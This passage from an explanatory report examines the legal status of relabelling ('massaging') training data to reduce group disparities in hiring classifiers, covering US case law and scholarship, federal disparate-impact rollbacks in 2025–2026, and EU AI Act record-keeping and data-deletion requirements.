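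In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) expected courts to treat many fairness methods as affirmative action and saw a serious risk that these methods would violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. They looked for support in cases on government contracts, which allowed racial remedies tied to an organisation's own past discrimination. Tying remedies to past discrimination in this way would favour local massaging, which corrects only the unexplained part of a gap, over ordinary massaging.

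Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, was more optimistic and concluded that both Title VII and the Constitution leave room for such methods. But all these articles except Kim's second one predate 2022, and none of the scholars predicted the result of *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious university admissions. The ruling weakens defences based on affirmative action, but it affects Kim's argument less because she denies that the correction is a preference.

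### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unequal effect. The Justice Department repealed its own regulations on unequal effect in federally funded programs that December, and other agencies followed in 2026:

- The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, as Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported.
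- The Education Department dropped its rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- The Federal Trade Commission ended enforcement in August. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, places it alongside the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending.
- The health department also eliminated the standard in a final rule, described in KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

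The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has submitted for White House review a plan to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further and called the commission's guidelines unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger, the office believes the guidelines push employers towards race-based decisions and act as a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". The Federal Trade Commission made a similar argument, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Massaging by race aims at this kind of racial proportionality, although neither statement was about relabelling.

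The Office of Legal Counsel would also require workers to identify an alternative that serves the employer's purpose equally well. A massaged classifier that agrees less often with the recorded labels might fail this test, unless the workers can show that those labels are biased.

Title VII and state laws remain in force despite these changes. Congress wrote liability for unequal effect into Title VII in 1991, and workers can still sue. Employers face less federal pressure to close a gap, but their legal risk is no lower if a court decides that they closed it by treating people unequally.

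### What a user should record

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the technical documentation required for high-risk systems in the EU. The documentation includes where the data came from, how the provider labelled and cleaned them, the reasons for key design choices, any trade-offs, and signed and dated test reports. The annex does not mention massaging, but based on its requirements, the employer with 200 applicants might keep a record like the following.

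| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Original labels | An unaltered copy, with 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women accepted |
| Rule of selection | The ranker and its inputs, both cut-offs, and how it breaks ties |
| Number flipped | Ten women from − to + and ten men from + to − |
| Justification | What the label should measure, evidence that the old labels were wrong, and why a less intrusive method would not do |
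| Result | Accuracy and acceptance rates for each group on unaltered test data, with and without massaging |
| Group data | Who had access, why they needed it, and when they deleted it |

The justification matters most in a dispute. A blind audit showing that most of the flips corrected errors would support the employer's claim that it was repairing its data. If the record showed only that the rates were unequal, the employer would have the kind of evidence that failed in *Ricci*.

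A list of individual flips reveals each listed person's group to anyone who can compare the old and new labels, because the direction of a flip depends on the group. If S is ethnicity, deleting the ethnicity column does not remove this information. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a special category receive the same protection as data that record it directly.

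The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but Article 4a requires them to delete special categories of data once they have corrected the bias. A provider could keep the original labels for their normal retention period, delete the altered labels after training and testing, and preserve the totals, cut-offs, code and test reports. An inspector could then check the method and the overall results, but could no longer reconstruct whose labels the provider had changed.
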